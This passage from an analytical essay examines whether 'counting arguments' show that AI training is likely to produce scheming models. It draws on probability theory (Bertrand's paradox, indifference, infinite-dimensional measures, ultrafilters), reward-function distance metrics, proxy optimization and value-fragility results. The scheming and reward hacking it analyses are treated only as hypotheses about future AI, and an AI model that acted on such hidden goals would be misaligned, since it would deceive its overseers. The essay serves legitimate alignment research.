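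The repair breaks down when a problem involves addition as well as multiplication. Suppose a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water, with at least 1 of each. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of water's share of the total gives a 27 percent chance that at least half of the liquid is water, while using the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water gives 50 percent. The same problem can arise with goals, since an AI might care partly about what happens within the episode and partly about what happens afterwards, and we could describe the balance as a share or as a ratio. Van Fraassen concludes that symmetry can settle a problem only after we have modelled it, and that modelling it already involves substantive assumptions about which parameters matter.

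A milder diagnosis is that Bertrand's question is incomplete. In *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* (1994), Louis Marinoff argued that the question is vague, that each clear version of it has its own consistent answer, and that the principle of indifference works for infinite sets if we state the problem unambiguously. Van Fraassen had already objected to this kind of response because the principle is meant to make up for missing information, and we no longer need it once someone tells us which parameter to treat as uniform.

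In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), Nicholas Shackel argued against Marinoff that distinguishing several clear problems does not resolve the paradox in the original one. He also rejected the symmetry argument by which the physicist Edwin Jaynes had singled out the answer 1/2, and he did not think we could resolve the paradox by being indifferent between the methods themselves. One difficulty with that last idea appears in the time-horizon example, where equal weights on the three parameters in the table make the probability of a beyond-episode goal 50 percent. Adding 1/T² as a fourth parameter lowers the average to about 38 percent, and we could keep adding parameters indefinitely. Shackel concluded that the paradox remains unsolved and still counts as a refutation of the principle.

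Marinoff's answer is satisfactory if we can find out how someone drew the chord. It helps less if we can't, and someone asking about the goals of a future AI is closer to that position. To supply the missing details, they would have to describe what training favors, which the counting argument was meant to make unnecessary.

Others still hope to find the right parameter. In *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, Chechile offers a solution that identifies the problem's primary variable, then applies the principle of maximum entropy to it under constraints derived from a mathematical analysis. Even if geometry determines the primary variable for chords, a similar solution for goals would have to justify choosing T, log T or a discount factor as the primary variable.

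### Ignorance without probabilities

In *Ignorance and Indifference*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2008) defends the principle of indifference, which almost everyone else blames for the contradictions. He thinks it is obvious that we should believe equally in outcomes when we have no grounds for preferring one to another, and that the contradictions appear only when we also assume that beliefs must be probabilities.

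He strengthens the paradox to block the reply that one description might be more natural than the others. Suppose a glass contains wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. Then the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2. We can turn either description into the other by swapping "water" and "wine", so any reason to favor one ratio applies equally to the other. Yet the probability that there is more water than wine is 2/3 if we spread probability evenly over the first ratio, and 1/3 if we spread it evenly over the second.

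A uniform distribution over the logarithm does treat these two ratios alike. But Norton shows that if we are ignorant enough, there will be other symmetries, and no probability distribution can satisfy them all. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. We could just as well use 1 − x, which has the same range and gives back x when the operation is repeated. The same is true of 1 − √(2x − x²). If our beliefs about 1 − x must match our beliefs about x, then x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.5. If our beliefs about 1 − √(2x − x²) must match them too, then x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. Both can be true only if there is zero probability that x lies between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument with starting points other than 0.5 removes the probability from everywhere else.

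Norton proposes that complete ignorance is a single degree of belief, which we should give to every proposition that is neither certainly true nor certainly false. One of his arguments starts from the idea that if we are completely ignorant about a claim, we should believe it exactly as much as its denial. "The model is a schemer that wants paperclips" implies "the model is a schemer", so we can't believe the first more than the second. Likewise, "the model is not a schemer" implies "the model is not a schemer that wants paperclips", so we can't believe the first denial more than the second. Since we believe each claim exactly as much as its denial, we must believe the two original claims equally. No probability distribution that gives some weight to other kinds of schemer could have this result.

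If this is the right way to represent ignorance, then a completely ignorant person has no reason to think a schemer more likely than a non-schemer, and adding goals to the list of schemers' goals doesn't change that. But Norton grants that Bayesian updating does not turn this state into ordinary probabilities as evidence arrives, and it is hard to see how a developer could use it to decide how much to spend on guarding against scheming. It also describes complete ignorance, whereas people know quite a lot about how developers train AI systems. Norton allows equal probabilities when we know enough to identify the right way to divide the possibilities.

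### White's defense of indifference

In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), the philosopher Roger White defends the principle by arguing that the paradox arises even if we never mention probability. His argument concerns evidential symmetry, which holds between two propositions when our evidence supports neither more than the other. Applied to the cubes, the argument is as follows.

1. The evidence is symmetric between "the side is at most 1/2" and "the side is more than 1/2".
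2. The evidence is symmetric between "the volume is at most 1/8" and "the volume is between 1/8 and 1/4", since these are intervals of equal length.
3. "The side is at most 1/2" and "the volume is at most 1/8" describe the same cubes, and so do "the side is more than 1/2" and "the volume is more than 1/8".
4. So the evidence is symmetric between "the volume is more than 1/8" and "the volume is between 1/8 and 1/4".

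The last line looks absurd. Its first claim covers everything in the second plus six more intervals of the same length, so the evidence surely supports the first more strongly. But this line doesn't depend on the principle of indifference, because nobody has yet inferred equal probabilities from symmetric evidence. White infers that at least one of the symmetry judgements must be false. Any theory of evidential support has to explain which one, so there is no special reason to blame the principle.

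This is an effective reply to the charge that the principle contradicts itself, but there are two ways to resist it. Norton would accept the fourth line, since in his state of complete ignorance a claim and a part of that claim have the same standing. One could also question whether symmetry carries over from one pair of propositions to the next, as the argument requires. It plausibly does if "symmetric" means that the evidence is evenly balanced, but it may not if the word means only that the evidence doesn't favor either side. For example, someone might have no basis for ranking a symphony against a novel or a slightly better version of that novel, and still be sure which version of the novel is better. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also argues that White's defense of indifference fails.

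Even if White is right, his defense does little to justify counting goals. It protects the principle by restricting it to cases where the evidence is symmetric, but it doesn't tell us which cases those are. To apply the principle to a time horizon T, we would first have to know whether our evidence is symmetric between ranges of T that span equal numbers of hours, equal ratios of hours or equal steps in a discount factor. The evidence can't be symmetric in all three ways, and knowing nothing about T doesn't show that it is symmetric in any of them.

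## Infinite goal spaces

Some goal spaces have no uniform distribution, unlike the cubes, the chords and the time horizons, where the problem was having too many to choose from.

### Endless lists and endless lines

A set of goals is countably infinite if its members can be put in a list with a first entry, a second entry and so on, without end. One example is the set containing "make exactly one paperclip", "make exactly two paperclips" and a similar goal for every larger whole number. Another is the set of all goals that someone could write down in English, which can be sorted by length and then alphabetically.

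A uniform distribution over an infinite list of goals would give every goal the same probability, ε. Under the standard axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, the probabilities of all the goals must add up to 1 even though there are infinitely many of them, a requirement called countable additivity. If ε is one in a million, the first million and one goals already have a total probability above 1, and any other positive value also gives a total above 1 after enough goals. If ε is zero, the total is zero, so no value of ε satisfies the axioms.

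The probability distributions that do exist on such a list are all lopsided. Their probabilities add up to 1, so some finite number of goals at the front of the list must have at least 99 percent of the total, and the infinitely many goals after them share the rest.

The same argument works for a line that has no ends. Suppose we label goals by how many coins a model would give up for one paperclip, and allow any real number, including negative ones for models that dislike paperclips. A uniform distribution would give equal probabilities to stretches of equal length. We can cut the line into stretches of length 1, which form an endless list, and again no single probability will do for all of them. Length is still a perfectly good measure on the line, but its total is infinite, so it is not normalizable: we can't rescale it into a probability measure. (Cosmologists meet the same obstacle when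 a physical constant could take any value.)

The time-horizon example avoided this problem by limiting T to 10,000 hours. Without an upper limit, there is no uniform distribution over T or over log T. There is still one over 1/T, because 1/T stays between 0 and 1, and it still gives a beyond-episode goal a probability of one percent. But if we keep the limit and raise it step by step, that probability approaches 100 percent under the other two distributions. It would be strange to settle on one percent just because only the distribution over 1/T works without a limit.

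### Goals as functions

A complete goal gives a value to every possible state of the world. If there are n states, each goal is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and we can compare sets of goals by their volume. If there are infinitely many states, the space of goals has infinitely many dimensions and no equivalent of volume.

The exact theorem is that on an infinite-dimensional separable Banach space, the only locally finite, translation-invariant measure is the trivial one, which gives every set size zero. A Banach space is a collection of objects that we can add together and multiply by numbers, as we can with functions, with a notion of distance that leaves no gaps. It is separable if some infinite list of its points includes points as close as we like to any point in the space. The continuous functions on a closed interval are an example, if we take the distance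 between two functions to be the largest difference between their values. A measure is translation-invariant if adding the same object to every member of a set doesn't change the set's size, just as sliding a line segment doesn't change its length. It is locally finite if every point has some ball around it to which the measure gives a finite size.

*Prevalence* (1992), by the mathematicians Brian Hunt, Tim Sauer and James Yorke, gives a short proof that is easiest to picture in the space of endless lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. It shows that if a translation-invariant measure gives a ball of radius 1 in this space a finite size, it gives the whole space size zero. Suppose the ball around the origin has finite size. On each axis, mark the point half a unit from the origin. Any two of these points are about 0.71 apart, so balls of radius 1/4 around them don't overlap, and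 each fits inside the large ball. There are infinitely many axes, so there are infinitely many small balls. They all have the same size by translation invariance, and if that size were positive, their total size would be infinite, which is more than the large ball can contain. So each small ball has size zero. Because the space is separable, an endless list of such balls covers it, so the whole space has size zero too.

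Relaxing the requirement doesn't help much. A weaker requirement is that translating a set of size zero leaves it with size zero. Every bell curve on the ordinary line satisfies this, but Hunt and colleagues note that no probability measure on these infinite-dimensional spaces does.

This makes precise a complaint in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. One commenter considered treating goals as functions from world-states to real numbers and called uniform sampling from that space "extremely, extremely cursed" without further constraints. The same commenter doubted that any serious argument for scheming had ever relied on such a distribution rather than on a rough idea of how complex different goals are. If that is right, the theorem doesn't apply to those arguments, but their proponents have to defend weighting goals by complexity.

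Further constraints can produce a distribution. Suppose there is an endless list of states, and we draw a value for each one independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. This is a legitimate probability measure, and one could reasonably call it uniform. But for any infinite set of states we name in advance, such as those with more than a thousand paperclips, the values average 1/2 with probability 1, and so do the values of the states without them. Hardly any goal drawn this way is about paperclips or anything else. We also had to choose to make the values uniform, rather than their squares or logarithms, so the cube factory problem recurs at every state.

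Gaussian measures give more structured goals. A Gaussian measure on functions makes the values at any finite number of states follow a joint bell curve. To specify one, we need a mean, which we can set to zero, and a covariance, which determines how widely the value at each state varies and how closely the values at different states move together. Suppose a goal assigns one value to coins within the episode and another, independent value to coins afterwards. If both values have the same spread, the later coins matter more in 50 percent of goals. If the later value has ten times the spread, they matter more in 94 percent of goals, and if it has a tenth of the spread, in 6 percent. Choosing the covariance therefore roughly determines the percentage that we wanted to find by counting goals.

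The choice of measure matters even more when the goal space has infinitely many dimensions. Suppose each goal is an infinite list of numbers, and two measures both treat the numbers as independent and normally distributed with mean 0, but one uses a standard deviation of 1 and the other a standard deviation of 2. With probability 1, the average of the squared numbers converges to 1 under the first measure and to 4 under the second. The set of goals for which it converges to 1 therefore has probability 1 under the first measure and probability 0 under the second. If the lists were finite, the two measures could still give a set of goals different probabilities, but any set with probability 0 under one would also have probability 0 under the other.

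### Giving up countable additivity

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti accepted a probability of zero for each goal on an infinite list and gave up countable additivity instead. If probabilities have to add up only for finitely many goals at a time, every goal can have probability zero while the whole list has probability one. But, as the University of Pittsburgh's *Paradox* explains, the zeros then no longer determine the probability of an infinite set of goals, so we need another way to decide how probable the schemers' goals are.

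One candidate is natural density. A set's density is the value that its share of the first n entries on the list approaches as n grows. The even numbers have density 1/2 and the multiples of four have density 1/4, which matches intuition.

For goals, though, the answer depends on the order of the list. Suppose there are infinitely many schemers' goals, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and infinitely many others, n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on. If we alternate between them (s₁, n₁, s₂, n₂, ...), the schemers' goals have density 1/2. If we write down 999 schemers' goals, then one of the others, then the next 999 schemers' goals and so on, they have density 999/1000. Swapping the two kinds of goal in that list gives the schemers' goals density 1/1000. All three lists contain every goal exactly once. Goals have no natural order unless we rank them by something like simplicity, and then we have to justify the ranking.

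Density has other defects even for the whole numbers, where the order is not in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* points out that some sets have no density at all. Numbers with an odd number of digits make up about 10 percent of the numbers up to a million but about 90 percent of those up to ten million, and their share swings between these values forever. Uniformity can also be defined in more than one way, and *On the probability that two random integers are coprime* (2018) distinguishes three. A finitely additive probability might have to agree with density wherever density exists, stay the same when we add 1 to every number in a set, or give equal probability to each possible remainder on division by k. These requirements are not equivalent, and all three use the order or the arithmetic of the whole numbers, which a set of goals doesn't have.

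The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) discusses a proposal by Peter van Inwagen for the case where the order must not matter. Every finite set gets probability zero, every set that leaves out only finitely many entries gets probability one, and no other set gets a probability. If there were just three goals for non-schemers and infinitely many for schemers, a schemer would be certain, which would suit the counting argument. But non-schemers' goals have endless variants too, and with infinitely many goals on both sides, the proposal leaves the probability of scheming undefined.

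Norton, who argued that complete ignorance is not a probability, takes a more radical position in *The Material Theory of Induction*. He argues that if a machine picks a whole number without favoring any, the chances of its outcomes are not probabilities. He takes "without favoring any" to mean that relabeling the numbers doesn't change the chances. The numbers can be dealt into four infinite sets, like cards to four players. Relabeling can swap any two of these sets, so they have equal chances, and if the chance of a combined set is the sum of the chances of its parts, each has a chance of 1/4. But relabeling can also swap the first set with the other three combined, since both are infinite, which gives the first set a chance of 1/2. Norton concludes that the machine's chances can't be summed in this way, as probabilities can. If we treated goals like these numbers, an infinite set of schemers'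 goals would have the same chance as an infinite set of other goals, and we could never conclude that schemers are more likely because they have "more" goals.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes, whom Norton quotes, took the opposite view. He thought an infinite set has no probabilistic properties until someone specifies the limiting process that builds it from finite sets, and that the probability of an even number can be anything between 0 and 1, depending on that process. Norton objects that this excludes problems from real science in which the possibilities come in no particular order. Their disagreement hardly matters for the counting argument, because on Norton's view there is no probability, and on Jaynes's view we must first supply a process, which we cannot infer from the list of goals.

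### Infinitesimal probabilities

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, keep the fair lottery by allowing probabilities to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Every goal on an endless list can then have the same infinitesimal probability. Every set of goals also has a probability, and adding a new goal to a set always makes the set more probable. This avoids the odd result that a possible goal has the same probability as an impossible one.

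To find the probability of a set A, Benci and colleagues take the fraction of each finite set of goals that belongs to A, and then a kind of limit of these fractions over all the finite sets. The fractions usually don't converge in the ordinary sense, so the limit requires a free ultrafilter, a rule that consistently decides, for every collection of finite sets, whether that collection or its complement counts as decisive. There are uncountably many such rules, and they grant that it is hard to see what could give us conclusive grounds for preferring one.

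The choice of rule often makes only an infinitesimal difference. For example, the even numbers have a probability of 1/2 under some rules and infinitesimally less under others. But Kremer proved that one particular set of whole numbers can have any rational probability between 0 and 1, to within an infinitesimal, depending on the rule.

Schemers' goals are in the same position if there are infinitely many of them and infinitely many other goals, and we impose no further structure. We can add schemers' goals to any finite set of goals until they make up 99.9 percent of it, or add other goals until schemers' goals make up 0.1 percent. The first kind of enlarged set is decisive under some ultrafilters and the second kind under others, so the probability of scheming can be close to either figure.

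Benci and colleagues don't think this undermines their theory. They hold that different ultrafilters can be equally good models of the same situation, and that we should look at what holds under all of them and how much the answers vary. This seems sensible, but for schemers' goals the answers cover practically the whole range from 0 to 1, and the way to narrow that range is to add structure, such as an order on the goals.

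### "Almost every" goal without a measure

We may not need exact probabilities if almost every goal is a schemer's goal. Hunt and colleagues gave a definition of "almost every" for infinite-dimensional spaces that have no counterpart to volume.

A set is shy if some probability measure, confined to a compact (roughly, small and closed) region, gives probability zero to the set and to every translated copy of it. A set is prevalent if its complement is shy. For example, the continuous functions on an interval whose average is exactly zero form a shy set. If we take any continuous function and add a constant drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, at most one value of the constant makes the average zero, and the probability of drawing that value is zero. In this sense, almost every continuous function has a nonzero average.

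In a finite number of dimensions, the shy sets are exactly the sets with zero volume. In infinitely many dimensions, they keep the most useful properties of zero-volume sets. Translating a shy set gives another shy set, and so does combining an endless list of them. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), a machine-learning paper, uses a version of the definition that works within convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their members. The goals whose values all lie between 0 and 1 form a convex set.

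Under prevalence, almost every goal is a beyond-episode goal, because the goals in which nothing after the episode has value form a smaller space inside the space of all goals, and such subspaces are shy. This helps the counting argument less than it first appears to, because beyond-episode goals include those in which the future matters a billionth as much as the present, and these give a model next to no reason to scheme.

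We need to know how many goals give *enough* value to the future, and prevalence doesn't measure this. For example, consider the set of goals that give more total value to what happens after the episode than to what happens within it. Neither this set nor its complement is shy. Hunt and colleagues suggest an extension in which a set has an upper and a lower density, and has a definite size if the two are equal. This set has lower density 0 and upper density 1, because we can translate any compact region we sample from far enough in one direction that all its goals are in the set, or far enough in the other that none are. The extension also gives size zero to every bounded set, including the set of all goals whose values stay between minus a billion and a billion, even though that set is not shy.

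Topology offers another sense of "almost every", which goes back to the French mathematician René Baire. A set is nowhere dense if every interval contains a smaller interval that misses the set. A set is of first category if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and mathematicians regard such sets as small. The complement of a first-category set is called residual, and a property that holds on a residual set is often called generic.

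A set can be small in this sense and still have probability 1. Suppose we list the fractions between 0 and 1 and cover the first with an interval of length 1/20, the second with one of length 1/40, and so on, halving the length each time. The intervals have a total length of at most 1/10, so the points they miss have a total length of at least 9/10. But every interval contains fractions, so the missed points are nowhere dense. If we repeat this with covers of total length at most 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, the points that at least one cover misses form a set of length 1. A point drawn uniformly falls in this set with probability 1, yet the set is of first category. Hunt and colleagues give several examples that arise naturally, including the Diophantine numbers, which fractions approximate poorly. If we labelled goals by points between 0 and 1, almost every goal could be a schemer's goal by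 length even though the generic goal, by category, was not.

### Counting on a real computer

One reply is Carlsmith's point that a real computer allows only finitely many weight settings. A network with a billion weights stored in 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, and giving them all equal probability involves no paradox about infinity.

A commenter under *Counting arguments in AI safety* took the same approach with an imaginary network of a quadrillion layers. The commenter suggested that, of all the ways to assign its weights in a fixed floating-point format, some fraction would produce a superintelligence, and only a vanishingly small fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly. The post's author thought this was a more reasonable starting point than the alternatives under discussion, but no substitute for knowing how training selects among the possible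 weights.

This answers the objection that no uniform distribution exists. But it counts weight settings, and most of these presumably produce gibberish and have no goals. Nobody knows how many of the rest produce each goal, and the long list of things a schemer might want is little evidence about that. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* pointed out that "more schemers" is somewhat plausible as a count of functions, but as a count of settings it is an empirical claim that could easily be false.

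The count also depends on how the computer stores numbers. Two common 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, divide their bits differently between the size of a number and its precision. Ignoring sign, about 65 percent of the finite values in float16 lie between 1/1,024 and 1,024, compared with about 8 percent in bfloat16, which has many more very large and very small values. If we give every setting of the weights equal probability, a network with 100 weights is more than 10^90 times as likely to have them all in that range in float16 as in bfloat16. Carlsmith's invented ratio, 2^100 schemers' goals for every other goal, is about 10^30. Engineers choose between these formats for reasons such as numerical stability, and nobody would expect the choice to be evidence of what an AI is likely to want. We don't know whether it would raise or lower the schemers' share of the count, because nobody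 knows which weights go with which goals.

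## Exact targets, tolerance and measure zero

Arguments that AI systems will end up with the wrong goals often describe the right ones as a very small target. In the version that *Counting arguments in AI safety* criticizes, the goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of a vast space of possible goals. A stronger claim is that this part has measure zero.

### Probability zero and atoms

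A set has measure zero if the measure in use gives it size zero. When we measure a line by length, every point has measure zero, because we can enclose it in an interval as short as we like. An atom is a single point with positive probability. The uniform distribution on a line segment has no atoms, while the distribution of a fair die roll has six, one for each face.

If a measure over goals has no atoms, every individual goal has probability zero, including the goal the developers intended, the goal of making paperclips forever, and any schemer's goal. The set of all goals that someone could specify exactly in English also has probability zero, because the set is countable and countable additivity makes its probability a sum of zeros. Training still ends with some goal, just as a dart lands somewhere on the board. The intended goal's zero probability is therefore not evidence against that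 goal in particular, and it gives no reason to expect scheming.

A measure may also have atoms, even if training starts from a distribution without any. Suppose that training adjusts one number x to make (x − 3)² as small as possible, from a random starting point. The slope at x is 2(x − 3), so a step that subtracts half the slope takes x to x − (x − 3) = 3. The result is therefore 3 with probability 1, even though each starting point has probability zero.

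Atoms can matter for scheming. A standard way to simplify a model is to penalize the absolute size of its weights, which often sets some of them to exactly zero. In another invented example, let x be the weight that a model would otherwise give to what happens after the episode, and suppose that x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training instead gives the model the weight w that minimizes ½(w − x)² + |w|, then w is exactly zero whenever x lies between −1 and 1. In that case 68 percent of models don't care at all what happens after the episode, whereas practically none would have a weight of exactly zero under a measure without atoms.

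Some proposed measures over goals consist entirely of atoms, which are single goals with positive probability. The Alignment Forum text *random utility function* suggests choosing a goal by drawing a random computer program, with more weight on shorter programs. Every program then has a positive probability, and so does every goal that a program can specify.

### Allowing for near misses

An AI's goal only needs to fall within a tolerance neighborhood of the target, which is the set of goals close enough to be acceptable under a stated notion of closeness. Engineers face the same issue when they train robots to reach a given position. The probability of reaching an exact point in a continuous space is zero, so *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the usual practice of rewarding the robot for coming within a small distance ε of the point.

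A neighborhood of this kind normally has a positive size, but the size falls quickly as dimensions are added. Shrinking a ball to a fraction r of its radius multiplies its extent in each of d dimensions by r, and therefore multiplies its volume by r^d. Halving the radius leaves an eighth of the volume in three dimensions, and less than 10^-30 of it in a hundred. Even a ball with 97 percent of the original radius keeps only about 5 percent of the volume in a hundred dimensions. (If the whole space has infinite volume, every bounded neighborhood has a share of zero, however generous it is. Cosmologists know this as the problem of coarse-tuning.)

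Suppose a goal gives a weight to each of d features of the world, and that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the goal. Each goal is a direction in d-dimensional space. The cosine similarity of two goals is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose also that a goal is acceptable if its similarity to the target is at least 0.9, which allows an angle of up to about 26 degrees, and that probability is uniform over directions.

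In three dimensions the directions form the surface of a sphere, and the acceptable ones form a cap. The area of a cap is proportional to its height. This cap has a height of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, compared with 2 for the whole sphere, so its share is 5 percent. In d dimensions, the directions at an angle φ from the target form a sphere of radius sin φ with one dimension fewer, and the share of directions within an angle θ is

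∫₀^θ (sin φ)^(d−2) dφ / ∫₀^π (sin φ)^(d−2) dφ.

When d is large, nearly all of the upper integral comes from the edge of the cap, where sin φ is about 0.436. Each extra dimension therefore multiplies the share by a little less than 0.436.

| Dimensions that matter | Share of acceptable goals |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.008% |
| 100 | about 10^-37 |

Suppose that goals still have a hundred weights but only three of them affect outcomes. We should then compare goals only on those three. If a direction is uniformly random in a hundred dimensions, its direction within any three of them is also uniformly random, so the share is 5 percent again. The number of dimensions in which a goal can go wrong has changed, while the goals and the measure are the same.

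The figure of 10^-37 also applies to the neighborhood of the paperclip goal, or of any other goal. It means that a uniform draw would almost certainly miss the intended goal, but it doesn't show how many of the misses are schemers' goals, since a model whose goal is gold things in general would also count as a miss.

Changing the measure can reverse the result even if the tolerance stays the same. Suppose that training aims at the target, represented by an arrow of length 1 in a hundred dimensions, and makes an independent, normally distributed error in each dimension. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, more than 99.9 percent of the resulting goals are acceptable. If the standard deviation is 0.1, practically none are, because the hundred errors together form an arrow about as long as the target. Training therefore has to be more accurate in each dimension when there are more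 dimensions, but we can't find out how accurate it is by counting goals.

### What counts as close

The cosine was an arbitrary choice. Researchers have looked for notions of distance between reward functions that track behavior, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the ordinary distance between lists of numbers does not. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the goal unchanged but can produce a function far from the original, and a function and its exact opposite are close together if all their rewards are tiny.

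An earlier proposal by Gleave and colleagues, called EPIC, first removes any difference due to potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting the averages, so EPIC closely resembles the measure in the illustration. But in EPIC, disagreements count for little in situations that the chosen distribution gives little weight.

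STARC distances also ignore shifts of reward between the possible results of an action. Like Skalse and Abate's distances, they are small exactly when worst-case regret is low, a guarantee that EPIC lacks. Regret here is the true reward lost by switching to a policy that the other function prefers. Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The standard version of EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, while a similar STARC distance had 0.856. An apparently technical change to how EPIC's last two steps measure size cut its correlation to 0.052.

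Comparing reward functions only by their effect on behavior also removes dimensions. The environments in those tests had 32 states and 4 actions, so a reward function that depends on the state, the action and the next state is a list of 4,096 numbers. But *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that policies differ in only |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, which gives 96 here. Suppose directions are uniformly distributed and the required cosine is 0.9. The acceptable share is then about 10^-1479 if we compare all 4,096 numbers and about 10^-36 if we compare only what affects the ranking of policies. The second share is more than 1,400 orders of magnitude larger, but still tiny.

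Closeness to the target also doesn't determine how good the results are. Suppose an AI makes a single choice among 100 options, of which 50 are worth 1 to the developers and 50 are worth nothing. If the AI assigns each option an independent random value, it picks a good one half the time, even though hardly any such goals have a cosine similarity as high as 0.9 to the developers' values. Now suppose the AI shares those values exactly, except that it assigns 1.1 to one worthless option. After we subtract the averages, its similarity to the target is 0.976, yet it picks the worthless option. With a million options, the similarity would be above 0.99999 and the outcome just as bad. This is consistent with the guarantee that regret is at most a constant times the STARC distance, because the constant depends on the environment and can be very large.

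Karwowski and colleagues explain such jumps geometrically. If we describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction, and its best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. Tilting the direction slightly usually leaves the same corner farthest, but beyond a critical angle the best policy jumps to a different corner. In their experiments, they created proxies at various distances from a true reward function by mixing it with a random one, then optimized the proxies more and more strongly. In 19.3 percent of cases, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That percentage depends on the environments and proxies they used, so it isn't an estimate for AI systems in general.

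Under the strictest notion of closeness, only an exact match counts as close. Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem that when the available policies include all small variations on some policy, two unhackable reward functions must rank the available policies identically, unless one of them is indifferent among all of these policies. This is because if there is any angle between the two reward functions, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. For a finite set of policies, there are generally unhackable pairs that are not equivalent. When all small variations are available, exact agreement is the only acceptable result if we demand that improving the proxy never lowers the true reward, but a good outcome requires much less than that.

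### The fragility of value

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, meaning that optimizing the world for a slightly wrong description of what people value may produce a result worth nothing to them. In one of his examples, an AI with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

The tolerance for error in an AI's goal may be small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an environment with just three states in which a slight error in the reward leads to severe misalignment. The error is to give some reward to a state that is useful only as a step toward the real goal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the real goal is worth 100 points, and an AI that works toward it gets there once every 50 steps, for an average of 2 points per step. If the reward function mistakenly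 gives 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's value, for each step spent at the halfway stage, the AI scores highest by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

Suppose a goal assigns weights to a hundred features. Ten of the weights must each fall in an interval covering a hundredth of their range, and the other ninety don't matter. If the weights are independent and uniform, the acceptable share of goals is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. So value can be fragile even if most features tolerate error, and the argument works without measure zero, though it still depends on the uniform distribution. If training got each of the ten weights right 99 percent of the time, independently, it would get all ten right about 90 percent of the time.

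Yudkowsky's example of a goal that omits boredom is a poor fit for a measure without atoms. If every weight has a continuous distribution, a goal that gives boredom a weight of exactly zero has probability zero, just as the perfect goal does. Complete omissions can be likely only under a measure that puts positive probability on zero. Without such a measure, we need an argument that very small weights are just as harmful.

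*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general recent result on fragility. It describes the state of the world by n numbers between 0 and 1, and lets human value be any continuous function of the state that ranges from 0 to 1. Developers accept an AI's value function if, for states drawn from a testing distribution, the probability that it differs from human value by more than α is less than β. The paper proves that, however small α and β are, some acceptable value function makes human value fall to its minimum as the AI optimizes that function more and more strongly. The proof takes the true value function and adds a spike at the worst possible state, narrow enough to keep the new function within the tolerance.

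They also show that an AI can care about everything people care about and still go badly wrong by trading one thing for another at the wrong rate. A restaurant AI that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that catastrophic functions exist, and that estimating their probability would require a distribution over the functions training might produce. The example with 100 options shows how much the distribution matters. If the AI's valuation of each option has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability that it picks a worthless option is less than one in a billion. Suppose instead that the valuations are exact, except that each option has a 1 percent chance of an error so large that it looks better than any correctly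 valued option. If several options have such errors, each is equally likely to rank first. The AI then picks a worthless option about 32 percent of the time. Fragility is therefore much more worrying if training produces rare, large errors than if it produces many small ones, and we can't infer which kind to expect from the existence of a spike.

### A theorem about safe networks

The most explicit recent claim about measure zero, in Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025), concerns whole ReLU networks, a common type whose output is made up of linear pieces. A network is robustly safe if it never produces a catastrophic output, even when its input shifts by any amount up to ε. One theorem states that the set of weight settings that make a network robustly safe has measure zero. A second states that training will almost surely never find a safe network.

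In the proof of the first theorem, Yao defines a network's safety margin as the smallest distance from any input to the boundary where the output becomes unsafe, and treats a network as safe if this margin is at least ε. The proof assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights and that changing the weights in some direction reduces it. From this, Yao infers that every safe network has unsafe networks arbitrarily close to it, and takes this to rule out a positive measure for the set of safe networks.

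The inference fails. If a network's margin is strictly greater than ε, continuity implies that every network with sufficiently similar weights also has a margin greater than ε. These networks fill a small ball of positive volume in the space of weights. Such a network is easy to construct if the inputs are bounded, as pixel brightness is, and at least one output, such as "do nothing", is harmless. We can bias the network so strongly toward that output that no input can outweigh the bias. The network would be useless, but it and all sufficiently similar networks would be safe. Even if every safe network had unsafe networks arbitrarily close to it, the set of safe networks would not have to have measure zero. Every irrational number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, yet the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 have a total length of 1.

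Yao also argues that if the perfectly safe networks have measure zero, so do the networks that are safe to within any positive tolerance. Here Yao treats the networks that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true. In a simulation in the same paper, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below the threshold of 0.01. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but if the policies below that threshold had measure zero, we would expect to find none.

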